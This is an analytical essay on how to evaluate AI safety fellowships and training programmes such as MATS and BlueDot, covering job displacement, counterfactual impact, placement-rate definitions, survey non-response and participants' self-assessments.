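If a fellow finishes a good paper and a safety organisation hires her, her fellowship will count her as a success. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety talent programmes in 2026, argues that the field has grown only if two conditions hold: the fellow would not have got the job without the programme, and the job would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good. Asking participants or following up rejected applicants can help test the first condition. Testing the second requires asking employers, and none of the 17 programmes had published anything on that condition.

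### How the two conditions combine

Imagine that 20 graduates of a programme take safety jobs. Twelve would have found one anyway, which leaves eight. For five of those eight posts, the employer had an equally good candidate waiting. The programme has therefore added three people:

20 − 12 − 5 = 3

The gain would be zero if all 20 graduates had needed the programme but every employer had an equally good second choice. It would also be zero if no one else could have filled the posts but all 20 graduates would have applied without the programme.

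When a graduate takes a job that an equally good person would have filled, evaluators call it displacement. The loss to the field is sometimes smaller than it looks, because the runner-up may take another safety post that would have stayed empty. If two of five runners-up do this, the field gains two more people than if all five go back to banking. One employer's shortlist therefore isn't enough to estimate the loss, since a famous organisation may have candidates to spare while a small one has none.

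Displacement is also a matter of degree, because the second choice may be slightly worse. If the abilities of qualified applicants follow a bell curve, the best applicant is on average about 0.4 standard deviations better than the second best in a pool of 30, 0.7 in a pool of five and 1.1 in a pool of two. If there is only one qualified applicant, losing her leaves the post empty. The loss is smaller when employers can't rank applicants perfectly. If their assessments correlate 0.47 with later performance, the average that Sackett and colleagues found for combinations of common hiring methods, an employer who misses the first choice out of 30 loses only about 0.2 standard deviations of performance. The loss would be larger if a few researchers did most of the valuable work and employers could recognise them.

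### What the field is short of

In her review of hiring, Żurek found plenty of junior researchers but too few experienced ones to supervise them. She also found shortages of senior operations staff, grantmakers and fieldbuilders, who run fellowships, conferences and other projects that help the field grow. If she is right, most of the 2,000 to 2,500 people she expects to complete research fellowships in 2026 are looking for the jobs where displacement is most likely. Żurek had been in the field for only four months, and she warns that much of her material came from MATS and from grantmakers at Coefficient Giving.

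Kairos and Constellation argued in April 2026 that one of the largest gaps is in generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders. In their experience, a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research post may attract hundreds of applicants but often no more than five who meet the core requirements. By the calculation above, a good generalist would add much more than a good researcher with the same lead over the rest of the field. Kairos and Constellation were launching a residency for generalists at the time, so they had an interest in this conclusion. Their figures come partly from anecdotes, but any employer who keeps application records could check them.

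Christopher Clay made a related argument in 2025. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, of which only three were for people who didn't want to be researchers. He argued that someone better at research than 94 per cent of people would probably not get a research fellowship, even if they were better than 99 per cent at advocacy or government work. He also thought employers would prefer a manager who had come through MATS to an experienced manager from a technology company, because they would see MATS as proof of commitment.

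One person with long experience of hiring agreed about the preference but gave a different reason. They said they could train a researcher to manage people adequately, but couldn't give a career manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. Research fellowships may therefore supply some of the managers the field lacks, though only after several years. This argument is weaker for jobs such as running a conference.

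Employers' answers mostly fit this picture. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that hiring managers struggled to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Those in BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. A ten-week fellowship can select for these qualities, but it can't give a new graduate five years of government experience.

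#### Founders

Displacement is less of a concern for founders, provided nobody else was about to start the same project. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, lukeprog (2025) writes that Coefficient Giving and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. His examples include policy advocacy in neglected countries and work on better model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave.

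Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that researchers and prolific writers get more status than people who build organisations, and that this drives potential founders away. He acknowledges that he is a founder and has less evidence than he would like. Żurek found no solid data on whether founders are scarce.

Founders can also create jobs for other graduates. By May 2023, three MATS alumni had started teams or organisations, including Apollo Research, that were taking on researchers. This makes displacement harder to calculate, because a programme's earlier graduates may have created the vacancies that its later ones fill. New organisations still compete with existing ones for money and experienced staff, so the jobs they create do not always add to the total.

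### Evidence that good people remain scarce

Not everyone agrees that researchers are plentiful. Beth Barnes founded METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. In an interview reported in 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), she said that METR could raise the money to grow to many times its 35 staff but couldn't find the people. It was offering salaries of up to $503,000. A graduate who could do one of those jobs would probably meet the second condition, but more graduates who fall short of METR's standard would not relieve its shortage.

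*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that with one fewer hire the money would usually sit in an account. This indicates the value of an extra grantmaker rather than of a particular applicant, because if one applicant withdrew, Coefficient Giving might hire its second choice and still have the same number of staff.

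Demand could also rise. One reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected donors from Anthropic to bring much more money into the field, after which people would be the main constraint. In late November 2026, Luisa Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027* urged everyone who could help to move into AI safety, because the next 12 to 18 months might be decisive. That is an argument for filling posts quickly, but if thousands of people responded and organisations did not create more posts, displacement would increase.

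### Testing for displacement

A post may stay empty for months because the employer is slow to hire, rather than because candidates are scarce. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* is based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or work on recruitment. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post, yet interviewees reported that positions stayed open for months. Some employers explicitly preferred an empty post to the risk of a bad hire. One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

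Employers also found it hard to judge applicants' quality. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage. Another organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Jobs may therefore stay vacant for a long time because employers are cautious, because suitable candidates are scarce, or both.

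Thomas-Walters suggests measuring how long vacancies last, how often employers readvertise them and how many people apply per hire, as well as asking managers why searches failed. Each measure needs a further check:

| Measure | What suggests scarcity | What else could explain it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of vacancy | The post stays open for months | Slow or cautious hiring | Record when the first candidate passed the work test |
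| Failed search | Nobody met the standard | Low pay, a confusing advertisement or an unrealistic standard | Find out whether similar employers hired the rejected candidates, and how they did |
| Qualified applicants per post | One or none | The advertisement reached too few people | Compare with similar posts that employers advertised more widely |
| The manager's second choice | A weaker candidate or an empty post | The manager is justifying the decision | Use scores recorded before the decision |

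If the first candidate passes the work test in week three and the employer makes an offer in week thirty, the delay is not due to a lack of candidates. The delay still matters because, on Rodriguez's timescale, an eight-month search uses up roughly half the time that counts. A programme that helps an employer decide sooner can add months of work even if it adds no new people.

The most direct test is to ask hiring managers, when they make an offer, what they would have done if this person had not applied. They might have hired someone equally good, hired someone weaker, readvertised, or left the post empty. Thomas-Walters thinks this is close to a one-question survey. Organisers should ask at that point because managers who have worked with someone for a year may struggle to imagine having chosen anyone else. A short follow-up on the second-choice candidate would show whether that person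 found another safety job.

80,000 Hours has published something close to this for its headhunting service, reporting 15 placements in which the organisation hired someone it was not otherwise considering. The figure doesn't measure how good the employers' next choices were.

A larger study could take old shortlists, remove a programme's graduates and count the qualified people who remain. Suppose only six qualified people applied for a post, two from each of three fellowships. Removing any one fellowship's graduates leaves four candidates, so evaluators who assessed the fellowships separately could conclude that each was dispensable. But removing the graduates of all three leaves nobody to fill the post. A funder deciding whether to renew one fellowship should therefore remove only that fellowship's graduates, while a funder deciding whether to support fellowships at all should remove the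 graduates of all fellowships.

### From a job to useful research

A graduate who meets both conditions may still produce nothing useful, and much depends on supervision. Hiring managers and research leads interviewed by MATS Research said that each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before quality suffered. Suppose a team leader has eight hours a week for four junior researchers. Adding a fifth reduces each person's share from 2 hours to 1.6. The team gains only if the new researcher contributes more than the other four lose, and a placement rate doesn't measure that loss.

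Some larger organisations had the opposite problem. They had enough people to supervise new staff, but internal headcount limits prevented them from hiring. If the number of posts is fixed and other qualified applicants are available, a graduate who gets a post displaces one of them. AI companies also tend to use their own engineers for the jobs that turn safety research into working products, so a fellowship cannot assume that its graduates will get those jobs.

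Graduates who leave a well-funded programme may lose access to computing as well as a mentor. In an earlier MATS alumni survey, 29 per cent of respondents were doing alignment research independently. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than universities can afford. Most safety experiments need much less, but independent researchers are still limited to questions they can answer with small or publicly available models. A programme that teaches methods that require a company's computers should check how many of its graduates will work at such a company.

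The choice of topic may matter more than either. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorts the projects offered by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by research theme, and describes each project as a bet. If the bet is wrong, a fellow can learn a great deal, get a job in the same area and spend years on a question that makes little difference to safety. Programmes could ask graduates a year later why they still work on their fellowship topic. It would be worrying if most said it was the best job they could get.

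Aiming for jobs can also make the research worse. One MATS mentor thought most of the projects at a recent end-of-programme poster session were fairly shallow, and blamed the incentives. Even when mentors want careful thinking, a finished project that employers can understand helps a fellow's career more. For the next cohort, this mentor chose people who would be happy to think without producing much. Such fellows might do badly on a twelve-month placement measure, so a programme that wants both finished projects and careful thinking should judge the two separately.

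### Graduates who work on capabilities

Some graduates go on to do capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. If that work brings more powerful systems sooner, safety researchers have less time to prepare, so a training programme could do more harm than good.

MATS answered this concern in 2023. It argued that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway, because the typical scholar was already a master's or PhD student in a technical subject. It advertised mainly to people worried about AI risk and paid much less than an industry internship. It also estimated that one additional typical MATS scholar working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. Kidd has since put the number closer to 100, though he thinks 10 is also plausible. He reports that eight MATS alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities.

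The ratio was more favourable in the earlier alumni survey, at about 35 to 1, with 49 per cent employed on alignment or control and 1.4 per cent on capabilities. More alumni may have moved into capabilities since then, or those who had already moved may have been less likely to answer the survey.

A defender of MATS illustrated the ratio argument with invented numbers. If the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. That is better for safety even though half the graduates went into capabilities research. The ratio is a sensible measure if progress on each side is proportional to the number of researchers, because doubling both groups would then double the safety work done each year but halve the years available to do it.

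By the same reasoning, a programme would improve matters even if it sent nine people into capabilities for every one it sent into safety. That should make anyone suspicious of counting heads. An unusually good engineer may speed up an AI company far more than an average one, and a safety researcher may achieve nothing. With these numbers, the benefit and harm cancel out when

influence ratio = (safety graduates ÷ capabilities graduates) × (capabilities researchers ÷ safety researchers)

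The influence ratio is how far graduates in capabilities outperform the average capabilities researcher, divided by how far graduates in safety outperform the average safety researcher. With Kidd's 8:1 and the invented 10:1, MATS would do net harm only if this ratio exceeded 8 × 10 = 80, which is very unlikely for typical alumni.

The result depends on what counts as a safety job. Critics argue that some work on making current models reliable helps companies build stronger ones faster, without solving the problems those stronger models will bring. If half the alumni in safety jobs were doing capabilities work, the ratio would be 4:5 instead of 8:1, and the break-even point would fall from 80 to 8, low enough that a few exceptional people could change the result.

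The founding of an AI company is the most serious case. One critic argued that early efforts to interest people in AI risk led, loosely speaking, to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the efforts were probably very harmful overall if those companies are counted. Others replied that anyone who counts them must also credit the same efforts with creating a movement that takes the risks seriously. They added that so much money now goes into AI for other reasons that a new recruit speeds it up much less than the early ones did. This last point matters most to a programme deciding whether to run next year.

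A more specific risk for programmes that train founders is that their graduates will sell training environments to the big AI companies. In the discussion of Kidd's essay on founders, a commenter who hires for Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, predicted that many young founders would end up doing this. Kidd knew of two such companies that had come out of the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organisations promoting AI safety. The commenter replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and expected many more such companies within a year or two. Programmes can check this prediction by recording what their graduates' organisations sell, and to whom.

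Thomas-Walters's two conditions apply to harm as well as benefit. A graduate who joins a capabilities team speeds it up only if she would not have ended up there anyway and the company would not have hired someone just as good. Large AI companies have many strong applicants, so displacement probably removes much of the harm. But the same argument reduces the benefit organisers can claim for graduates who join a company's safety team, if that team could also have hired someone equally good.

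## Choosing outcome measures and reporting them

Before a fellowship can publish a placement rate, it has to decide which jobs count as successes. For example, it could count an engineer who makes models more reliable at a large AI company as a success, or as a graduate lost to capabilities work. It also has to decide when to check on graduates, whom to include and what to assume about those who don't reply. These choices can change the placement rate more than most improvements to the programme would.

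### Measures for projects, jobs and research

Organisers can first measure the work fellows hand in. Kidd has suggested that a panel of experts assess each fellow's research at the end of the programme, because MATS's most valuable results, such as new organisations and influential papers, usually take another 6 to 18 months to appear. A panel could report within weeks, in time for organisers to change the programme for the next cohort.

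A project grade may be high because the mentor had a good idea, or low because the fellow tried something risky and honestly reported that it failed. Judges can also disagree without noticing. Someone who hires technical staff in industry described a recruitment round that failed because the panel members had different ideas of a strong candidate, which nobody could see from the final score. Before the next round, the panel wrote down its criteria and agreed how much each one mattered. To check another panel for the same problem, this person suggested asking its members to write down separately what they were scoring, and comparing scores wherever two people had read the same application. Fellowships can run both checks on project grades. If two judges' grades for the same project typically differ as much as grades for different projects, the grades are too unreliable to use.

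To measure career outcomes, Thomas-Walters proposes counting the applicants who work full time on AI safety eighteen months after the admissions decision. Counting from the decision rather than the end of the programme gives admitted and rejected applicants the same amount of time. Most of these jobs are visible on LinkedIn, so the measure doesn't depend on people answering a survey. But it treats someone who found a job after three months the same as someone who took seventeen, so it misses the acceleration that MATS mainly aims for. Organisers should also record the month each person started their job.

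The late measure should be whether other people use the research. Counts of papers are a poor substitute. MATS included blog posts and code when it reported that three-quarters of its spring 2024 extension scholars had published. A conference had accepted work from 57 per cent of those who had published, or about 43 per cent of all the scholars. Citation counts can mislead for years. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the students who eventually did best had fewer citations than their peers for about ten years. A paper on a crowded topic also collects citations because many people are writing about it, and some of them cite it to say it is wrong.

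A programme could instead ask graduates, two or three years later, to name anyone who has used their work, and then ask those people what they did with it. For example, an AI company might run a graduate's test on its models before releasing them, or another team might build on her dataset. The survey would miss any use that a company keeps confidential. Wide use also doesn't prove that the work was beneficial. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, is one of the most widely used techniques, but Kidd points out that people in the field seriously disagree about whether it has been good or bad for safety.

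Averages can also hide the results of a programme's few best participants. One person who has rated hundreds of applicants, including for ML4Good, thinks the three best participants in a bootcamp of 15 often achieve more than the other twelve combined, though they call the evidence circumstantial. If this is right, a programme's placement rate could rise while the programme got worse. Programmes should also ask outsiders to choose their few strongest results, and publish those results along with the number of graduates considered.

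Programmes can't wait three years for results before every decision, so evaluators may need a surrogate index, which economists sometimes use to forecast a late result from early ones. An evaluator would use past cohorts to estimate how project grades and first jobs predict later use of participants' research, then apply that relationship to a new cohort. This method can estimate a programme's effect only if the programme influences the late result entirely through the early ones and the old relationship still holds. The first condition fails if a mentor's reference gets someone a better second job, and rapid changes in AI research may well break the second.

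Organisers need quick feedback, but rewarding a manager for improving one short-term metric can skew admissions. If the metric were jobs within six months, the manager could improve it most easily by admitting people who already had offers. One reader of the audit recommended hiring a good manager and rewarding them in this way, arguing that programmes plainly work and should stop trying to prove it.

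### One cohort, five placement rates

Imagine that 60 people start a fellowship and 54 finish it. Eighteen months after the admissions decision, 36 of the finishers answer a survey. Of these, 18 have paid jobs in AI safety and nine more do other safety work, such as unpaid research. The organisers then look up the 24 people who didn't reply, including the six who dropped out. Six have paid safety jobs, 14 are doing something else, and four can't be traced.

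| What the organisers count | Sum | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any safety work, among people who replied | 27 ÷ 36 | 75% |
| A paid safety job, among people who replied | 18 ÷ 36 | 50% |
| A paid safety job, among people who finished | 18 ÷ 54 | 33% |
| A paid safety job, among people who started | 18 ÷ 60 | 30% |
| The same, after looking up those who didn't reply | 24 ÷ 60 | 40% |

The last figure is the best of the five. It would rise only to 47 per cent even if all four untraced people had paid safety jobs. If the organisers hadn't looked anyone up, they would have known only that between 30 and 70 per cent of the people who started had a paid safety job.

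Published figures also depend on how a job in AI safety is defined. In the spring 2024 extension, 61 per cent of scholars were working full time on AI safety and another 22 per cent were doing some safety-related work, for a total of 83 per cent. Yet MATS counted only 6 per cent as working at technical safety organisations. A third were pursuing independent research, and 22 per cent were doing PhDs. An independent researcher surely has a job only if someone is paying them, so the definition should say so. It should also give examples of hard cases, such as the person in the *MATS alumni impact analysis* who chose "AI capabilities" but described their work as both alignment and pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Thomas-Walters recommends that whoever applies the definition should not know who took part in the programme.

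Outcome figures also need a baseline. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, 123 graduates of that course, or 37 per cent of the cohort, were later working roughly full time on AI safety. Using the whole cohort as the denominator is better practice than using only the people who replied. But 18 participants were already doing such work when the course began, so the increase was 105.

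#### People who do not reply

MATS's earlier alumni survey had a response rate of 46 per cent, and 49 per cent of those who replied were employed on alignment or control. The share of all alumni in such jobs could therefore have been anywhere from 23 to 77 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left the field have less reason to answer, so the true share is probably below 49 per cent.

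Low response rates are common elsewhere. Generation, a job-training organisation that works in 17 countries, reports an average response rate of 48 per cent for its annual alumni survey and calls this a sign of engagement. It deserves credit for publishing the figure, but the survey provides no information about the roughly half of alumni who don't respond.

Payment can help to get surveys completed. The *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that every graduate of that online course completed an anonymous survey, because students had to confirm in a second, named survey that they had done so before they received their stipend. A fellowship could hold back a small final payment until participants complete the eighteen-month survey. Rejected applicants would need another incentive, and one reader of the audit suggested paying them $50 each. ML4Good asks participants to commit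 to later surveys when they apply. Thomas-Walters suggests adding a box to the application form that asks all applicants for permission to use their data in research.

### What 17 programmes had published

Thomas-Walters's audit covered programmes as different as BlueDot Impact's introductory courses, the Horizon placement scheme and Anthropic's fellowship. Thomas-Walters used AI to search for their published results, then checked every figure against the live page.

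| Practice | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published a comparison group of any kind, including a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began | 0 |
| Gave the response rate of the survey behind its results | 2 |
| Gave caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |
| Published a full cost per outcome | 1 |

The problem in the first row is the most serious, because nearly all of these programmes could have compared the people they admitted with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The problem in the second row is the quickest to fix, since writing down a definition takes an afternoon.

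Some of the strongest claims appeared in advertising and fundraising, where readers would least expect a careful account. LASR Labs said in recruitment posts that 90 per cent of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos gave its figure of 70 per cent (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. Several organisations published different figures for the same result in different places. Thomas-Walters noted that most of the programmes are small and few of their staff have any training in evaluation, and didn't suspect bad faith.

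Thomas-Walters also argued that the organisations with the most money shared the fewest details, comparing AI Safety Camp with BlueDot Impact. AI Safety Camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and was the only one to publish an outside assessment in full. BlueDot had raised $35 million and published its 25 per cent placement claim without a definition, denominator or method. Kidd replied that MATS has the most money of all these programmes and tries to share a lot of data, and the audit does describe MATS as one of the most transparent. BlueDot's account of its 2022 course was also much fuller than its current advertising. The pattern therefore isn't consistent, but an organisation with BlueDot's funding should be able to report a denominator.

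#### ML4Good's reply

The audit prompted ML4Good, which was not among the 17, to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only to apply for funding. The assessment gives a survey response rate, extrapolates to people who didn't reply, includes a full cost per outcome and puts caveats beside its main figure. ML4Good chose its outcome measures after the bootcamps ran but before it surveyed alumni, so what it already knew about its graduates could still have influenced the choice. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

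*ML4Good Summer 2026 Bootcamps Applications Open* (2026) describes camps with a technical track and a governance and strategy track. A single placement rate would combine people aiming for research posts with people aiming for policy or operations, so separate rates would be more useful. The document existed before the audit, which suggests that some programmes could report much more without new research.

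### Clay's alumni dataset

Outsiders can collect some of this information. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had attended at least one of nine fellowships, including MATS, ERA, Talos and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) fellowship. He found that 139 (21.5 per cent) had done more than one fellowship. Twelve per cent had done another beforehand and 11 per cent another afterwards.

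Twenty per cent of ERA's alumni went on to another fellowship, compared with 7 per cent at MATS. Clay thought repeating fellowships looked inefficient. A reader replied that some people may need six months of support rather than three, and Kidd compared the practice to students doing several internships. Both views affect what ERA should measure, because if its fellows often go on to further training, a job count at six months will make the programme look worse than it is.

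The dataset also shows roughly how much double counting there is between programmes. The totals for the nine fellowships add up to 665, which is 18 more than the number of people, presumably because some people attended two of the nine.

Clay judged that about 80 per cent of the alumni were working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract the data and, when a reader asked how he had defined such work, said he had been "eyeballing it a bit". He also estimated that 4.5 per cent worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Clay thinks the profiles represent only a third to a half of all alumni, so even if he classified every profile correctly, the true rate of AI safety work could be anywhere from 27 to 93 per cent. People who leave the field may well remove an AI safety fellowship from their profile, but senior people who want fewer messages from strangers may also do so.

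Clay asked for help working out how many people would have entered the field without a fellowship, and called this question the "golden egg". Thomas-Walters dated the appeal to January 2024, but Clay's post seems to be from the winter of 2025–26, which would mean the field has had months rather than years to respond.

### Who should do the evaluating

The audit could count only what programmes had made public. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail but never published the results, and he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. He doubted that an independent analysis would necessarily be better. The programmes' real aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly, so judging a programme takes detailed knowledge of AI safety research and strategy. People with that knowledge are hard to hire,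 and many of the best work for Coefficient Giving.

Other readers objected that evaluation is a separate skill that few people in AI safety have trained in. One pointed out that funders have a different task, choosing the best of the available grants, and can do it without measuring what any programme caused. Kidd agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be preferable, and said he would fund one himself if it weren't for the conflict of interest.

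His point about expertise applies more to some measures than others. Judging whether a paper made advanced AI safer requires deep knowledge of the field. But checking whether someone had a safety job after eighteen months requires a clear definition of such a job and a web search, and an outsider can do it at least as well as a funder.

Nobody else can check or learn from an unpublished analysis, even a good one. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) is an example of what a funder can publish. GiveWell, which recommends and funds global health charities, reviewed its support for New Incentives, a cash transfer programme in Nigeria, and found it about twice as cost-effective as expected. It attributed this to economies of scale and a fall in the value of the Nigerian currency. Coefficient Giving published an estimate that each dollar granted through its call for proposals from career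 programmes would create about $5,500 of social benefit. This is less informative because it was a forecast made when recommending the grants. One reader suggested that a funder who had to publish its reasoning might make worse decisions. A funder could avoid this by publishing what happened to participants and keeping its reasons for each grant private.

Outside evaluators are rarely completely independent. AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton, 2024), and the directors of the firm that carried it out were alumni of the camp. Readers needed to know about these ties, although they don't make the findings wrong. Programmes that evaluate themselves have the best data but also the strongest incentive to judge themselves favourably. One reader noted that MATS could analyse data on its own applicants privately and publish the results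 only if they were favourable.

A sensible arrangement would have programmes collect the data, people who know the field help define a good result, and someone with no stake in the answer classify the outcomes. The classification would follow a public, dated plan that commits everyone to publishing whatever they find. Coefficient Giving is well placed to require this. It received almost 500 applications to its careers call, noticed how differently applicants tracked their results, and said it was considering a project to set clearer standards.

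### A minimum report

The organisers of the invented cohort could report most of what matters in two sentences:

> Of the 60 people who started, 24 (40 per cent) had a paid job in AI safety eighteen months after we admitted them. Thirty-six answered our survey. We looked up the other 24 and could not trace four of them.

A full report on a cohort needs little more than a page:

- the definition of each outcome, with examples of hard cases, and the date on which the organisers wrote it
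- how many people applied, started and finished, and how many already worked in AI safety
- the follow-up date, counted from the admissions decision
- the response rate, what the organisers did about missing people, and the highest and lowest rates those people could produce
- the results of a comparison group, or a plain statement that there was none
- the full cost, including staff time and overheads
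- who classified the outcomes, who paid them, and any ties they have to the programme
- an explanation of any different figure the programme has published for the same cohort

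## Asking participants what would have happened without the programme

None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison group, so organisers who estimate the difference their programme made usually ask their alumni. Adding a question to a survey takes five minutes, requires no data on rejected applicants and gives an answer for each person. Without such a question, a small programme would often have no estimate.

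Participants have only experienced what happened with the programme, so they have to guess what would have happened without it. A fellow who found her mentor through MATS doesn't know whether another researcher would have answered her email a month later. Gratitude to the people who helped her may lead her to overstate the programme's effect, and knowing how things turned out makes the steps that led there seem more necessary than they were. Fellows for whom things turned out well are also more likely to answer the survey.

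### How well people judge a programme's effect on them

Researchers can check participants' answers against a randomised trial, because the control group shows what would have happened without the programme. *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2012) does this with a trial of American job training at 16 sites in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Interviewers had asked trainees whether the programme helped them get a job or perform better in one.

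| Group | Said it helped | Estimated effect on earnings over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Adult men | 63% | +$538 |
| Adult women | 65% | +$751 |
| Young men | 67% | −$777 |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 |

Only the gain for adult women is clearly larger than chance would produce. Still, the two groups that gave the most favourable answers show no sign of a gain. Four groups are too few to prove much, so Smith and colleagues also estimated effects from trainees' individual characteristics. They found no relationship between those estimates and trainees' answers.

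The answers did track whether trainees had jobs, how much they earned and, in many cases, how much their earnings had risen. They seem to have judged the programme's effect by how well they were doing. If AI safety alumni do the same, more of them will credit their fellowship when the field is hiring fast, regardless of how much the fellowship helped.

People can also misremember their earlier abilities in a way that makes a programme seem to have worked. Smith and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Conway and Ross, who randomly assigned students to a study-skills course that didn't work. Afterwards the students rated their skills no higher than before, but they believed they had improved because they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had reported at the time.

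Asking more precise questions does not always solve the problem. McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, surveyed entrants to a business plan competition whose winners received $50,000 on average. He asked winners to estimate the percentage chance that they would still be running a firm if they had lost, and what staff numbers and sales they would have had. Winners overestimated how much the prize had helped their firms survive and grow. Their answers also did not show which groups had benefited most, so a programme could not use such answers to decide whom to admit.

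More encouragingly, a study of training and cash grants for young people in Africa by Jakiela and co-authors found that participants had remarkably accurate beliefs about how the programmes affected the kind of work people did. Smith and colleagues tested two more American programmes for their later book, *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (2021). One showed no relationship between participants' answers and the programme's effects, but the other, a welfare reform in Connecticut, showed a modest one. Participants in Connecticut were asked whether they agreed that, because of a time limit on benefits, they "went to work sooner" than they otherwise would have. Smith and colleagues suspect that this wording helped because it refers to a specific event that participants had some control over. Alumni may therefore be better at judging whether a fellowship got them into a job sooner than at judging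 how much it improved their research.

### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot's analysis of its 2022 alignment course has an advantage over most alumni surveys, because the organisers had participants' written career plans from before the course. They received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. In 2024 they looked everyone up online and sent out a survey, and found that the number working in the field had risen from 18 to 123. The 123 are 36 per cent of the 342, not the 37 per cent that BlueDot reports.

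Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot credits the course with accelerating their careers. The other 20 had planned something else or had made no career plans, and BlueDot credits the course with bringing them into the field. At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,500, and the cost per person depends on whom it includes:

| Whom the course gets credit for | People | Cost per person |
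|---|---|---|
| Every newcomer | 105 | £1,430 |
| Newcomers with no earlier interest in an AI safety career | 20 | £7,520 |
| A bare majority of those 20 | 11 | £13,680 |

The last row is there because BlueDot gives two versions of its claim. It believes that "most of" the 20 would not be working in AI safety without the course, according to the body of the analysis, but it counts all 20 in the conclusion.

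The true number could also lie well outside this range, because people don't always do what they plan. Many people who intend to enter a field never do, so some of the 85 may have entered only because of the course. If a quarter of them would otherwise have given up, that adds 21 people. On the other hand, the 20 were curious enough to apply for a course on AI alignment, ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the field was growing quickly, so some of them would probably have changed their plans anyway.

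A better calculation starts with the 324 people who were not yet in the field, about 32 per cent of whom entered it. If 20 per cent would have done so without the course, the course added about 40 people, at £3,760 each. If 30 per cent would have, it added about eight, at £18,800 each. Nobody knows which percentage is closer to the truth, and the survey answers can't show it. BlueDot could get some evidence by looking up how many of the 108 applicants it didn't admit entered the field, though they were presumably weaker candidates on average.

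BlueDot also says that in 2022 it had no reliable record of who attended or did the reading. Someone who accepted a place, skipped most sessions and later found a safety job would count towards the 123. With attendance records, BlueDot could at least have checked whether people who dropped out early entered the field nearly as often as those who finished. It now tracks attendance at every session.

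### MATS's alumni surveys

MATS's earlier alumni impact analysis had 72 respondents, a response rate of 46 per cent. That implies about 157 alumni, not many more than MATS now admits in one cohort, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The analysis reports that 78 per cent of respondents were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. It gives the same figure for the share who said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

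Combining "possibly" with "probably" makes it hard to estimate how many publications depended on MATS. Suppose "possibly" means a one in four chance that a publication depended on MATS, and "probably" means three in four. Of every 100 respondents, 78 gave one of these two answers. If all 78 chose "possibly", about 20 publications depended on MATS, but if they all chose "probably", about 59 did. MATS could have avoided this ambiguity by reporting the two answers separately.

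The question is also about only one particular publication. Without MATS, a researcher might have spent those months writing a different paper that was just as good. She could truthfully say that her MATS paper would not exist without the programme, even though the field would have lost nothing if she hadn't joined.

In the same analysis, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without pay. This suggests that they valued MATS highly and didn't join for the stipend, but it doesn't show that they needed the programme. Someone willing to work unpaid for ten weeks is unusually committed and might have found another way into the field. Others may have been willing because they had no other way in. To tell these groups apart, MATS would need to ask what other offers they had.

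MATS has said it is preparing an update. Its May 2026 analysis includes newer figures from the 2025 alumni survey, but these don't cover what alumni would have done without the programme. The job figures also need checking. MATS lists 94 per cent of the 18 respondents from the latest group as working at an AI safety organisation and 100 per cent as working at a leading AI company, so at least 17 people appear in both categories. Safety teams at the companies might explain the overlap, but MATS's written summary gives a lower range of 50 to more than 80 per cent for safety organisations.

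### Coefficient Giving's surveys

In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, 60 per cent of the 329 respondents named something the organisation had funded as a major influence, but nearly all of the respondents had entered the field or were on their way into it. A programme with no effect can still do well in such a survey. Suppose a quarter of students interested in AI risk join a university group, and joining changes nobody's career. A quarter of those who later enter the field will then have been members, and some will remember the group as important. Medical researchers deal with the same problem by questioning healthy people as well as patients. Coefficient Giving could ask the same questions of people who were equally interested in AI risk at university but now do something else. If the same share of them had belonged to a group, the groups probably made little difference to who entered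 the field.

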